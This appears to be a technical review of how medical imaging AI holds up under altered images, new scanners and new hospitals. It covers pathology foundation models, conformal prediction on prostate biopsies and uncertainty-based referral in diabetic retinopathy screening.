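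Real repeat images have exposed similar instability in other tools. *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology* reports that DERM, a skin-lesion tool, gave the same label to images of the same lesion from two iPhones in 72.9% of cases, and to images from either iPhone and a Samsung in only 60% to 62%. Yet for squamous cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the AUC was 0.89 on both iPhones and 0.85 on the Samsung, so the phones would have seemed nearly interchangeable if compared by AUC alone.

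In a milder example, from cervical screening in Zambia, two images taken with the same model of phone at the same visit received the same result for 79% of women, according to *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy*. Most disagreements involved the middle category, "indeterminate", and only 23 of 920 women had one image rated "normal" and the other "precancer". *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout* (2022) reports that Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many runs of one network, made severity scores for knee arthritis and cervical images more consistent between pictures from the same visit.

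### MedFM-Robust: 40 alterations and seven larger models

Young and colleagues tested networks that answer one question about one kind of image. Developers now also build on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) presents a benchmark for testing these models on altered images. It includes 40 types of alteration across eight kinds of medical imaging. Twelve are general, such as noise, blur, compression and rotation. The other 28 imitate faults of particular equipment, including the streaks that metal implants cause in CT scans, uneven brightness in MRI, acoustic shadows in ultrasound and reflections in endoscopy.

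The researchers set the severity of each alteration by structural similarity, a measure that equals 1 when two images are identical. A search procedure adjusts the alteration until similarity falls between 0.90 and 0.98 at the mildest level and between 0.50 and 0.59 at the most severe, though some alterations never reach the most severe level.

Five of the models are vision-language models, which take an image and a written request and reply in text. LLaVA-Med, MedGemma and MedGemma-1.5 are medical, while GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are general-purpose. The five models answered questions about images, wrote captions, and marked a named structure with a box, a task called grounding. Each task used 500 samples.

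| Model and task | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, altered images | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, questions | 67.0% | 30.9% | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini, questions | 50.0% | about 44% | 12% |
| MedGemma, grounding | 65.4% | 22.3% | 66% |
| MedGemma-1.5, grounding | 69.2% | 29.0% | 58% |

On questions, the medical models all lost less than 20% of their accuracy, and MedGemma lost only 3.1 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model that Google has since superseded, scored highest on clean images but lost 36 points on altered ones, ending below GPT-4o-mini. Cui and colleagues do not explain the drop. In their breakdown by alteration, the largest loss is around 8 points, for blur, which seems too small for the breakdown to include Gemini. The result is weak evidence that medical training makes a model more robust, because GPT-4o-mini is also general-purpose and lost only 6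 points.

Every model's captions lost less than 0.02 on BLEU, a score based on the words a caption shares with a reference text. This small drop doesn't rule out serious errors, because a caption that wrongly reported "no fracture" could share nearly all its words with the correct one.

Cui and colleagues blame the collapse in grounding on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. They had fine-tuned the medical models for grounding with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. But the models without fine-tuning scored between 0% and 10% even on clean images, so their scores could not have fallen much. Grounding may instead be more fragile because it requires an exact position.

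The two segmentation models, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, allow a better comparison because the team fine-tuned each in several ways. These models outline a structure such as a tumour, and the score is the area shared by the model's outline and the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover. Across both models, altering the images lowered the score by an average of 0.025 after full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and by nearly twice as much, 0.048, after LoRA.

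Most of the difference comes from SAM-Med2D. Under the general alterations, its score fell by 0.051 with LoRA and 0.019 with full fine-tuning, while MedSAM's fell by 0.025 and 0.021. LoRA also did worse on clean images, where SAM-Med2D averaged 0.77 over the five datasets, compared with 0.90 with full fine-tuning. Developers who have the computing power for full fine-tuning therefore do not have to trade accuracy for robustness here.

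A test without medical alterations can miss serious weaknesses, but the results do not show that these alterations are generally more harmful than others. The benchmark's case for them is that nine of the 15 most damaging alterations in segmentation were specific to medicine. That is 60%, but 70% of the benchmark's 40 types are medical, and the segmentation tests used only 19 types, so a list of the worst 15 leaves out just four. The results for each dataset are more informative. After full fine-tuning, both models lost more performance to medical alterations than to general ones on skin lesions and two glaucoma tasks, but less on brain MRI and endoscopy. In MedMNIST-C, three of the four networks did best, relative to AlexNet, on the faults specific to the type of image.

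### Do altered images predict failure at a new site?

A hospital wants to know how a model will do on its own scanners and patients, and critics doubt that artificial noise and blur can tell it. The best-known evidence for their view comes from everyday photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models on both altered images and newly collected ones. Models that are more accurate on the standard test also tend to be more accurate elsewhere, so the researchers subtracted this advantage:

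Effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted images − accuracy expected from the standard test score

Effective robustness to artificial corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by the same procedure as the original test set. Many models with high effective robustness to corruptions had little or none on the new photographs.

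*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), however, reports a test on real blurry photographs in which every method that had helped against artificial corruptions helped again. The two findings are compatible because real blur resembles artificial blur, whereas new photographs differ from old ones in many ways at once, such as background, viewpoint and lighting. Taori and colleagues also found that some single corruptions, including blur and brightness, were better predictors than the average of all corruptions.

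The choice of alterations therefore matters. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) sorted 40 corruptions into six groups. Training a model against one corruption in a group tends to help it against the others in that group. They then built thousands of small benchmarks from these corruptions and compared models' scores on them with the models' accuracy loss on ObjectNet, a set of objects photographed from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. The average correlation was 0.70 when a benchmark's six corruptions came from two groups, and 0.76 when one came from each of the six groups. These correlations are much higher than the earlier figure of 0.24 partly because Laugros and colleagues did not subtract the advantage that models with higher standard test scores already have.

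In medicine, the most direct evidence favours the critics. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from one make of scanner and tested them on X-rays from another, after matching the patients by age and diagnosis. They compared the real change in performance with the change under five simple alterations to the images. The change under sharpening correlated best with the real change, at 0.30. They also trained a generative model to redraw each X-ray as if the other scanner had taken it, and the change in performance on these images had a correlation of 0.93 with the real change.

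Part of that gap reflects only whether each method predicted a rise or a fall. Performance fell when the classifiers moved to Philips scanners but rose when they moved to the other make, and the simple alterations failed to predict the rise. The advantage is smaller, 0.49 against 0.13, on a measure of whether two methods put the results in the same order. The researchers also used each simple alteration at only one strength, so a broader set might have done better. On mammograms, tests with the simple alterations showed almost no loss in performance where real scanners caused substantial drops. The redrawn images correctly predicted the direction of the change in 96% of cases but underestimated its size.

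Redrawing requires training the generative model on images from the new scanner. The images do not need diagnoses, which are often harder to obtain, but a developer cannot use redrawing to prepare for a scanner until someone has collected images from it.

In *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions*, Maron, Haggenmüller and colleagues (2021) tested three ways of making melanoma classifiers more stable, using both artificially altered images and real repeat photographs. All three helped, but the improvement on the real photographs was minor.

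Perturbation tests still have a use despite the critics' objections. The diagnosis of a mole does not depend on which way up the photograph is, so a classifier that changes its answer when the image is rotated has a fault, whether or not that fault predicts how it will perform at another hospital. Passing the test proves little about performance at a new site, which can differ in ways the test left out. Pathology slides, for example, differ between laboratories that stain and scan them differently.

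The uncertainty matters most when making a model more robust lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained networks to ignore fragile patterns that people cannot see but that help with classification. On retinal scans, this lowered balanced accuracy from 82.9% to 72.6% on ordinary images and raised it from 27.7% to 60.9% on the altered images of MedMNIST-C. Mouton and colleagues tested only artificial alterations, so a hospital that accepted the ten-point loss on ordinary scans would not know whether it would gain any accuracy when its scanner changed.

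## Prostate biopsies: models that recognise the hospital, and prediction sets

Artificially altered images are a poor guide to how a model will perform at a new hospital. In pathology, researchers can measure a hospital's influence more directly, because they can often tell from a model's internal description of a tissue slide where the slide came from. To diagnose prostate cancer, pathologists examine thin cores of tissue from a needle biopsy, decide whether they contain cancer, and grade any cancer from 1 to 5 on the scale of the International Society of Urological Pathology (ISUP). The grade influences whether a man is treated or only monitored, so it matters if the hospital a slide came from affects the grade a model gives.

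### How a slide identifies its hospital

A laboratory preserves the tissue, slices it, stains it with dyes and scans the glass slide. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) lists tissue processing, staining reagents and scanners as sources of variation unrelated to disease. Slides of the same cancer from two hospitals can therefore differ in colour and sharpness consistently enough to identify the hospital.

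Many recent pathology systems build on a foundation model trained on unlabelled slides. Software cuts each slide into small patches, and the foundation model converts each patch into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A developer then trains a small classifier to make diagnoses from the embeddings. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) explain in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that embeddings also reflect which hospital a slide came from, because training without labels rewards a model for capturing any pattern that recurs across images, and a laboratory's staining recurs just as tissue types do.

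Recognising the hospital is dangerous when the hospital predicts the diagnosis. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of training patches, and 90% of those from hospital A show cancer but only 10% of those from hospital B. A classifier that ignored the tissue and answered "cancer" for every patch from A and "normal" for every patch from B would be right 90% of the time. It would also score 90% on test patches with the same proportions of cancer, but only 50% if half the patches from each hospital showed cancer. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, describes a model that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

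### The robustness index

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured whether disease or hospital has more influence on the embeddings. They used 2,000 patches covering five cancer types from five medical centres. For each patch they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings, its nearest neighbours, and calculated:

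Robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

Both counts are totals over all patches. For example, take one breast cancer patch from hospital A and its ten nearest neighbours. Four are breast cancer from A, two are breast cancer from elsewhere, three are other cancers from A, and one is another cancer from elsewhere. Six neighbours share the patch's cancer type and seven share its hospital, so the index is 6/7, or 0.86. With a second model, four of the ten are breast cancer from elsewhere and only one is another cancer from A, while the other two counts stay the same, so the index is 8/5, or 1.6.

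A value above 1 means that cancer type has more influence than the hospital, but the hospital's influence may still be large. If a model grouped these 2,000 patches by cancer type alone, about a quarter of each patch's neighbours would still come from its own centre by chance, and the index would be about 4. Of the ten foundation models, only Virchow2 exceeded 1, with 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

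A simple classifier could identify the medical centre from the embeddings of any of the ten models with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 69% to 83% accuracy. With embeddings from an eleventh model, which was smaller and designed for robustness, accuracy was much lower for both, at 69% for the centre and 49% for cancer type.

The centre also contributed to wrong answers. De Jong and colleagues classified each patch by its nearest neighbours and, when the answer was wrong, checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the patch's own centre, compared with the one in five expected if the centre had no influence.

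De Jong and colleagues doubt that a classifier can cleanly ignore the irrelevant differences between images, which would be one defence of a foundation model that registers every real difference. Hospitals also differ in the patients they treat, so removing all traces of the hospital may remove information about disease.

Grisi and colleagues' results suggest that the balance between the influence of the tissue and that of the hospital matters more than whether the hospital is detectable. On lymph-node images, they could identify the hospital with 91% to 100% accuracy from the embeddings of all 20 pathology models they tested, and with 91% accuracy from those of a model trained on ordinary photographs. When they deliberately linked diagnosis to hospital in the training data, classifiers lost less accuracy if they used embeddings in which the tissue had more influence than the hospital. The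 rank correlation for this relationship was 0.88 to 0.93 for hospitals in the training data and 0.64 to 0.85 for new ones.

### Attempts at repair

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 20 models, 28 types of tissue and disease, and 34 medical centres. Its version of the index leaves out neighbours that match a patch on both disease and hospital, or on neither, and measures the share of the remaining neighbours that match on disease. In the example above, the first model would score 2/5, or 0.4, and the second 4/5, or 0.8. When disease and hospital have equal influence, the score is 0.5 on this scale and 1 on the earlier one, so the scores are not comparable.

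In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) report that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877. Kömen and colleagues also tried two repairs that do not require retraining the foundation model. Stain normalization recolours images to match a reference, and batch correction adjusts the embeddings to reduce differences between centres. Even when used together, they did not eliminate the loss of performance across centres.

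A good average score can also hide vulnerable patches. Grisi and colleagues point out that the newer index leaves out any patch whose nearest neighbours each match it on both tissue and hospital or on neither. On the lymph-node images, that excluded more than half the patches for every model. Their own measure covers every patch by including more distant neighbours until some are informative. Even for Virchow2, which had the joint highest median score, the hospital had at least as much influence as the tissue for 13% of patches.

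### Grading at a second hospital

A model that grades prostate biopsies can perform much worse on slides from a hospital whose slides it wasn't trained on. In *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts*, Gustafsson and Rantalainen (2024) used 10,616 biopsies from PANDA, a public collection, taken from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands and the Karolinska Institute in Sweden. They measured agreement with the recorded grades by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. A classifier built on the foundation model UNI scored 0.888 when the training and test slides came from both hospitals. When trained only on Radboud slides and tested on Karolinska slides, it scored 0.247.

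All 11 pathology foundation models showed a large drop in performance. The drop remained substantial when the slides from both hospitals had the same mix of grades. Some of it may reflect differences in how the two hospitals' pathologists assign grades, which the experiment did not separate from differences in the images. Training on more Radboud slides did not reliably improve performance at Karolinska, but replacing a small share of them with Karolinska slides brought performance close to that of a classifier trained only on Karolinska slides.

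Larger foundation models may not solve the problem. Kömen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and the robustness index. But in Gustafsson and Rantalainen's test, newer models trained on at least twice as many slides as their predecessors transferred only slightly better, if at all. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) found that mid-sized models matched or beat the largest ones, although all the foundation models were more robust than older networks.

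A change of scanner alone can have little effect on the grade. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) tested three models on the same prostate slides, scanned on three scanners. The average kappa between scanners ranged from 0.905 to 0.956, and most disagreements were by one grade. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026), a study of soft-tissue tumours, found that some foundation models performed well despite changes in both staining and scanner, particularly when training included a few slides with varied staining.

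### PANDA-PLUS-Bench

A model can recognize individual slides, not only the hospital they came from. Ebbert and Della Corte released PANDA-PLUS-Bench in December 2025 to measure this. It contains 2,770 patches from nine biopsies of nine patients, all from Radboud, so differences between hospitals cannot affect the results. Expert-checked annotations label each patch as benign or as Gleason pattern 3, 4 or 5, the growth patterns that determine the ISUP grade. Telling pattern 3 from pattern 4 matters most, because it can determine whether a patient is monitored or treated.

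The researchers tested seven foundation models in two ways. They first trained a simple classifier on 80% of a slide's patches and tested it on the rest. Then they trained it on eight slides and tested it on the ninth. They also checked how often they could identify a patch's slide from its embedding, which random guessing would get right 11% of the time.

| Model | Slide identified | Accuracy within a slide | Accuracy on a new slide |
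|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | 80.7% | 71.5% | 50.8% |
| Virchow2 | 81.0% | 71.8% | 47.2% |
| UNI | 84.6% | 76.7% | 51.9% |
| UNI2 | 85.0% | 71.5% | 47.6% |
| Phikon | 84.6% | 74.6% | 47.7% |
| Phikon-v2 | 85.0% | 72.2% | 47.2% |
| HistoEncoder | 90.3% | 79.6% | 59.7% |

Accuracy fell by 20 to 27 percentage points on a new slide. Some of that drop occurs because a classifier trained on one slide also learns which pattern is most common there, which is unrelated to staining or scanning. Always choosing a slide's most common pattern would be right for about 55% of patches on the average slide. On new slides, always answering "pattern 4" would be right about 46% of the time, and four of the seven models did barely better than that.

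Virchow2 had the highest robustness index in the study by de Jong and colleagues, yet it tied for the lowest accuracy on new slides. HistoEncoder, trained on prostate tissue, was the most accurate on new slides even though its embeddings identified the slide most often. Its advantage may partly reflect its larger patches, which show more surrounding tissue. The ranking of the models is uncertain because it is based on nine slides.

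The benchmark also includes seven altered versions of the patches. Slides were still easy to identify with all colour removed, so some of the identifying signature must come from texture and other features. This may help explain why stain normalization only partly fixes the problem.

### How conformal prediction works

If a model may be unreliable on some slides, it would help to know which ones. Conformal prediction replaces the model's single answer with a prediction set, a list of possible answers built to contain the true one at a chosen rate. It works with any model that scores the possible answers, including language models. For a target of 95%, the steps are:

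1. Set aside 999 cases with known diagnoses that played no part in training the model.
2. Give each case a nonconformity score, which is high when the true diagnosis looks wrong to the model. A common choice is one minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis.
3. Sort the 999 scores from smallest to largest and take the 950th as the cut-off.
4. For a new case, calculate the score for every possible diagnosis, and keep each one whose score is at or below the cut-off.

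If the cut-off is 0.90, a diagnosis stays in the set when its probability is at least 10%. A biopsy with a 97% probability of being benign and a 3% probability of being cancer gets the set {benign}. A biopsy with probabilities of 80% and 20% gets {benign, cancer}, which rules nothing out, so a pathologist has to decide. A set can also be empty. With a cut-off of 0.30, a diagnosis would need a probability of at least 70%, so probabilities of 60% and 40% would both be too low.

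The guarantee is that the set contains the true diagnosis at least 95% of the time:

P(true diagnosis is in the prediction set) ≥ 0.95

If the new case comes from the same source as the 999, the score of its true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the scores are put in order. The set includes the true diagnosis whenever that score is in the first 950 places, which has a 95% chance of happening. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated. A weaker model can meet the same target with larger, less useful sets, and *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) reports that more accurate models tended to produce smaller sets.

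The 95% coverage is an average over patients. If 10% of biopsies contain cancer, a method could cover 97% of benign biopsies but only 77% of cancers and still reach 95% overall. Developers can prevent this by calculating a separate cut-off for each diagnosis from held-out cases with that diagnosis, as *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) does for patients who may develop dementia.

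The assumption that new cases resemble the held-out ones is called exchangeability, and a new hospital can break it in two ways. Unfamiliar staining may lower the probability the model gives to the true diagnosis, so that it misses the cut-off more often. The mix of diagnoses may also change. In the example with 97% and 77% coverage, overall coverage would fall to 87% at a hospital where half the biopsies contained cancer, even if the images looked the same. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrates both failures. Using a separate cut-off for each diagnosis protects against a change in the mix of diagnoses, but not against a change in the images.

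### Conformal prediction on Swedish biopsies

In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (2022), Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues applied the method to biopsies from a screening trial in Stockholm. They trained an AI system on 6,951 biopsies and used another 837 to set separate cut-offs for benign tissue and cancer. The main test covered 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners.

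Without conformal prediction, the system made 14 errors, missing ten cancers and calling four benign biopsies cancer. With the confidence level set at 99.9%, it missed one cancer and made no other errors, but it flagged 175 biopsies (22%) for a pathologist. At the error rate of about 2% that the researchers cite for pathologists, the flagged biopsies would add three or four errors, for a total of four or five. The total could be higher, because the flagged biopsies are probably harder than average.

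The held-out sample was too small for a 99.9% guarantee. By the counting argument above, ruling out a diagnosis at that level requires at least 999 held-out cases with that diagnosis. Olsson and colleagues had 471 benign biopsies and 366 with cancer, enough for guarantees of about 99.8% for benign biopsies and 99.7% for cancer. The one missed cancer among 354 is an error rate of 0.3%, which is consistent with the 99.7% guarantee.

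Grading was much harder. The system alone gave the wrong ISUP grade for 33% of cancers. At an 80% confidence level, the prediction set was wrong for 18% of them and empty for 2%. It contained only the correct grade for 37% and several grades for 43%. On a separate set of 87 biopsies that 23 specialists had graded, the prediction sets at this level included 83% of the specialists' individual grades. Much of the system's uncertainty about grades therefore resembles disagreement among experts.

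The researchers also tested the system on 179 biopsies with unusual tissue. It made 44 errors on its own and three with conformal prediction, which flagged 143 of the biopsies (80%). Of the 108 benign biopsies that resembled cancer, the system with conformal prediction flagged 106, which a pathologist would still have had to examine, and wrongly called the other two cancer.

### Other scanners and hospitals

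The guarantee failed when the scanner changed. Olsson and colleagues had images of 449 slides, each scanned on two makes of scanner. When they trained on images from one make, the error rate on images from the other exceeded the chosen limit at every confidence level, although the guarantee held on images of the same slides from the make used in training. This is compatible with the close agreement between scanners in the 2025 prostate study, because a model's probabilities can change enough to break the guarantee while its top answer stays the same. The guarantee also failed on slides from Karolinska University Hospital and from Stavanger University Hospital in Norway, where both the laboratory and the scanner were different.

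These failures could serve as a warning. The researchers estimated that a statistical test could detect the change after 49 slides from the new scanner, 10 from Karolinska or 12 from Stavanger. Detecting the change would not restore the guarantee, so the hospital would need to recalibrate the system before relying on it.

Later studies of other diseases found much of the same pattern. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, combined conformal prediction with two other safeguards to distinguish the two main types of this cancer. At a 95% target, the number of misclassified patients fell from 14 to fewer than four, and the system left about 15 patients to pathologists. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (2026) found that prediction sets for cervical cell images reliably included the true class but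 often added unlikely ones, which may make them unhelpful.

Coverage has also fallen short on data from other sources. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* (2026), four versions of conformal prediction with a 95% coverage target achieved between 78% and 85% on pancreatic cancers from a different group of patients. One version corrected for differences between the groups but did no better than the same method without the correction. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports coverage close to the target on images from the original source but too low on two outside collections. In one of those collections, the failures were concentrated in severe disease.

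Recalculating the cut-off from local cases can restore coverage. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* (2026) describes a test on 2,000 blood cell images from an outside collection. The researchers used half to set a new cut-off, and coverage on the other half was 94.6% against a target of 95%, a difference that chance could easily explain. A hospital doing the same would first need experts to label its own cases, and would have to repeat the work if a new scanner or stain changed the images enough.

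## Retinal scans: referring the cases a model is unsure of

The prostate study used conformal prediction to refer uncertain biopsies to a pathologist. The RETINA Benchmark tests this kind of referral by scoring models on the cases that remain after a clinician has taken the ones the models are least sure of. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) builds the benchmark from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The task is to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes that can lead to blindness.

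Medical experts had graded each photograph from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced form). The benchmark counts grade 2 and above as sight-threatening, because patients at those grades are referred to an ophthalmologist under international guidelines. A model has to decide whether a photograph shows sight-threatening disease.

The main training set contains 35,126 photographs from the United States, about a fifth of which show sight-threatening disease. In the country shift, models trained on these photographs are tested on 2,929 from India, taken of different patients with different equipment. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) describes the Indian scanners as cheaper but more modern. Many of the images are blurred or dim.

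The severity shift leaves grades 3 and 4 out of training and then tests models on 3,524 photographs with those grades. All of these photographs show sight-threatening disease, so a model's accuracy on them equals its sensitivity.

### How the methods produce uncertainty

Band and colleagues compared 12 methods, all using the same network design. The simplest is a single network with fixed weights that outputs a probability of disease. Uncertainty is highest at 50%, but the network makes only one prediction per scan, so there is no second prediction to compare it with that could reveal gaps in the network's training.

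Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from one network by switching off random parts of it on each run. Developers normally do this only during training, so that the network does not rely too much on any one part. In this benchmark they also do it during testing, running the network five times on each photograph and averaging the probabilities.

Variational inference replaces each fixed weight with a range of plausible values. Working out exactly which weights the training data support is not feasible for a large network, so the method looks for the best approximation q within a simple family of distributions. It chooses q to maximize

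E_q[log p(y | X, θ)] − KL(q ‖ p),

where θ stands for the weights, X for the training images and y for their labels. The first term rewards weights that explain the labels. The second penalizes q for moving away from p, the distribution assumed before training. The common mean-field version treats every weight as independent of the others. To make a prediction, the software draws several sets of weights from q and averages the results. Monte Carlo dropout is itself a rough form of variational inference.

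A deep ensemble is several separately trained networks, each with a different random starting point. The benchmark's ensembles have three members, which triples the computation needed for training. The researchers also built ensembles of the variational and dropout networks.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

The benchmark measures uncertainty by entropy. For a probability of disease p, this is

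H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0 when p is 0% or 100%. With several predictions for one photograph, the entropy of their average splits into two parts:

H(average p) = average H(p) + disagreement

The average entropy of the individual predictions estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the ambiguity in the image. The remainder estimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the limits of the model and its training. Suppose an ensemble of four networks rates three photographs:

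| Probabilities of disease | Total uncertainty | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 97%, 97%, 97%, 97% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |

The average is 50% for the first two photographs. In the first, every network's estimate is close to 50%, and a sharper photograph might help. In the second, the individual estimates are fairly confident but contradict each other, so more training examples might resolve the disagreement. Band and colleagues refer cases by total uncertainty, since either kind can lead to an error, and both photographs would go to a clinician. The third would not be referred because its total uncertainty is low, even though all four networks are wrong if that eye is healthy.

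The split also does not show which diagnosis is in doubt. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) therefore divides epistemic uncertainty among the possible grades. The grade matters because a patient whose sight-threatening disease is missed can lose their vision, while a false alarm leads only to a follow-up examination.

### Referring severe cases, and what it costs

A referral curve is another way to draw the risk–coverage curve. It plots accuracy or AUC on the remaining cases against the share referred, so referring 30% means a coverage of 70%. Accuracy rises with referral if the uncertainty scores are useful and stays flat if they are no better than random.

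Without referral, the deep ensemble's accuracy on the severe cases was 74.5%, so it missed about a quarter of the patients with the most advanced disease. Accuracy rose to 89.8% with half the cases referred and 97.0% with 70% referred.

*Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* points out that reporting only the improved accuracy leaves out the added work for clinicians. That work can be estimated for a clinic with 10,000 photographs, 455 of which show severe disease, the same share as in the US test set. The estimate assumes that clinicians read every referred photograph correctly and that the model refers severe and other cases at the same rate.

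| Share referred | Photographs clinicians read | Severe cases missed | Errors on other photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 116 | 1,021 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 23 | 177 |
| 70% | 7,000 | 4 | 77 |

The first 5,000 readings prevent 93 missed severe cases, or one per 54 readings. The next 2,000 prevent 19, or one per 105. The true workload would probably be a little lower, because the deep ensemble was slightly more uncertain about severe cases than about others.

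Changing the method would help this clinic more than the extra 2,000 readings. Monte Carlo dropout got 86.4% of severe cases right with no referral and 99.5% with half referred. At the higher rate, the clinic would miss about one severe case after 5,000 readings. The single network reached 93.2% with half referred, and the deep ensemble's extra training brought no clear benefit over it on these cases. Several variational methods did worse than the single network. The mean-field version was one of those that made many of their errors on severe cases with low uncertainty, which referral cannot catch.

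### Referring scans from another country

The models still performed well on the Indian images, as measured by AUC. The deep ensemble's AUC was 0.94 on these images, compared with 0.90 on the US test images. Nearly every method met the British National Health Service standard of 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity on the Indian images, but only the Monte Carlo dropout versions met it on the US ones.

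Referral worked much less well on the images from India than on those from the US. With Monte Carlo dropout, the half of the US images with the most uncertain predictions contained 86% of the model's errors. For India, that half contained 55%, barely more than the 50% expected from a random half. The table gives accuracy on the remaining images when half are referred.

| Method | US images | Severe cases | Indian images |
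|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 95.9% | 93.2% | 87.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 97.4% | 99.5% | 88.1% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 94.5% | 86.7% | 92.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 97.2% | 89.8% | 92.4% |
| Ensemble of mean-field networks | 95.4% | 87.4% | 93.7% |

Monte Carlo dropout ranks first in this table on US images and severe cases but second to last on Indian images, where the mean-field ensemble ranks first. The first two columns would therefore have been a poor guide for a hospital choosing a method for the Indian images.

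The AUC on the remaining images fell even further. For the single network, it dropped from 0.92 with no referral to 0.55, close to chance, with 70% referred, although accuracy hardly changed. The two measures can diverge when a model keeps mostly diseased eyes. Suppose it keeps 90 diseased eyes, all correctly given a disease probability near 100%, and ten healthy ones, five given a probability near 0% and five near 100%. Accuracy is 95%, but half the healthy eyes rank among the diseased ones, so the AUC is about 0.75. The fall in AUC therefore makes the harm to patients look greater than it is, but it does show confident errors that more referral will not remove.

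The mix of disease grades explains little of the failure. When Band and colleagues resampled the Indian images to match the US proportions, referral improved slightly but remained much worse than in the United States. They suspect that differences in equipment or patients caused the rest.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

A model that was more uncertain about foreign scans could at least warn a hospital that something had changed. Band and colleagues tested this with an AUROC, which here is the chance that an image from the shifted set gets a higher uncertainty than one from the original test set. For Indian images, it was below 0.5 with 10 of the 12 methods, meaning that these models were usually more certain about the foreign scans than the familiar ones. The deep ensemble scored 0.42 and Monte Carlo dropout 0.38. The best result, from the mean-field ensemble, was 0.52.

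Detecting unfamiliar images is also a different task from referring errors. On the severity shift, an ensemble using radial variational inference was best at marking severe cases as unusual, with an AUROC of 0.80, though it classified only 54.4% of them correctly. Monte Carlo dropout had the lowest AUROC, 0.35, but was among the most accurate methods. Severe retinopathy often looks like a stronger version of moderate retinopathy, so a model can be rightly confident about a severe case even if its training data included none.

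Local images can help even when they aren't used for training. The researchers set aside 733 Indian photographs and used them, together with US ones, to choose settings such as the learning rate. This raised the radial ensemble's average accuracy across the referral curve on the Indian test images from 80.8% to 94.6%, moving it from last place to first. The deep ensemble did not improve. However, its AUC with 70% of cases referred rose from 0.67 to 0.82 when the photographs were smoothed less heavily. The ranking of methods therefore depends partly on how well their settings happened to suit the Indian images.

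### What later studies found

In *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*, Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023) reproduced the country-shift failure and traced it to healthy Indian eyes that the model confidently called diseased. The model was usually uncertain about the diseased eyes it missed, so referral caught them. Further training on unlabelled images from both countries did not help. It made the network separate images by country more than by disease, much as pathology models separate slides by hospital.

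Two remedies did work: split referral and domain-adversarial training. Split referral sends a clinician the same proportion of "diseased" and "healthy" predictions, so that confident errors in one group are not missed because the model is less certain about the other. It requires no retraining, and it raised average accuracy across the referral curve from 91.7% to 94.4%. Domain-adversarial training penalizes a network for using features that reveal which country an image came from. It reached 96.0% but needs unlabelled images from the new site during training. Both remedies also improved referral on chest radiographs from a second source.

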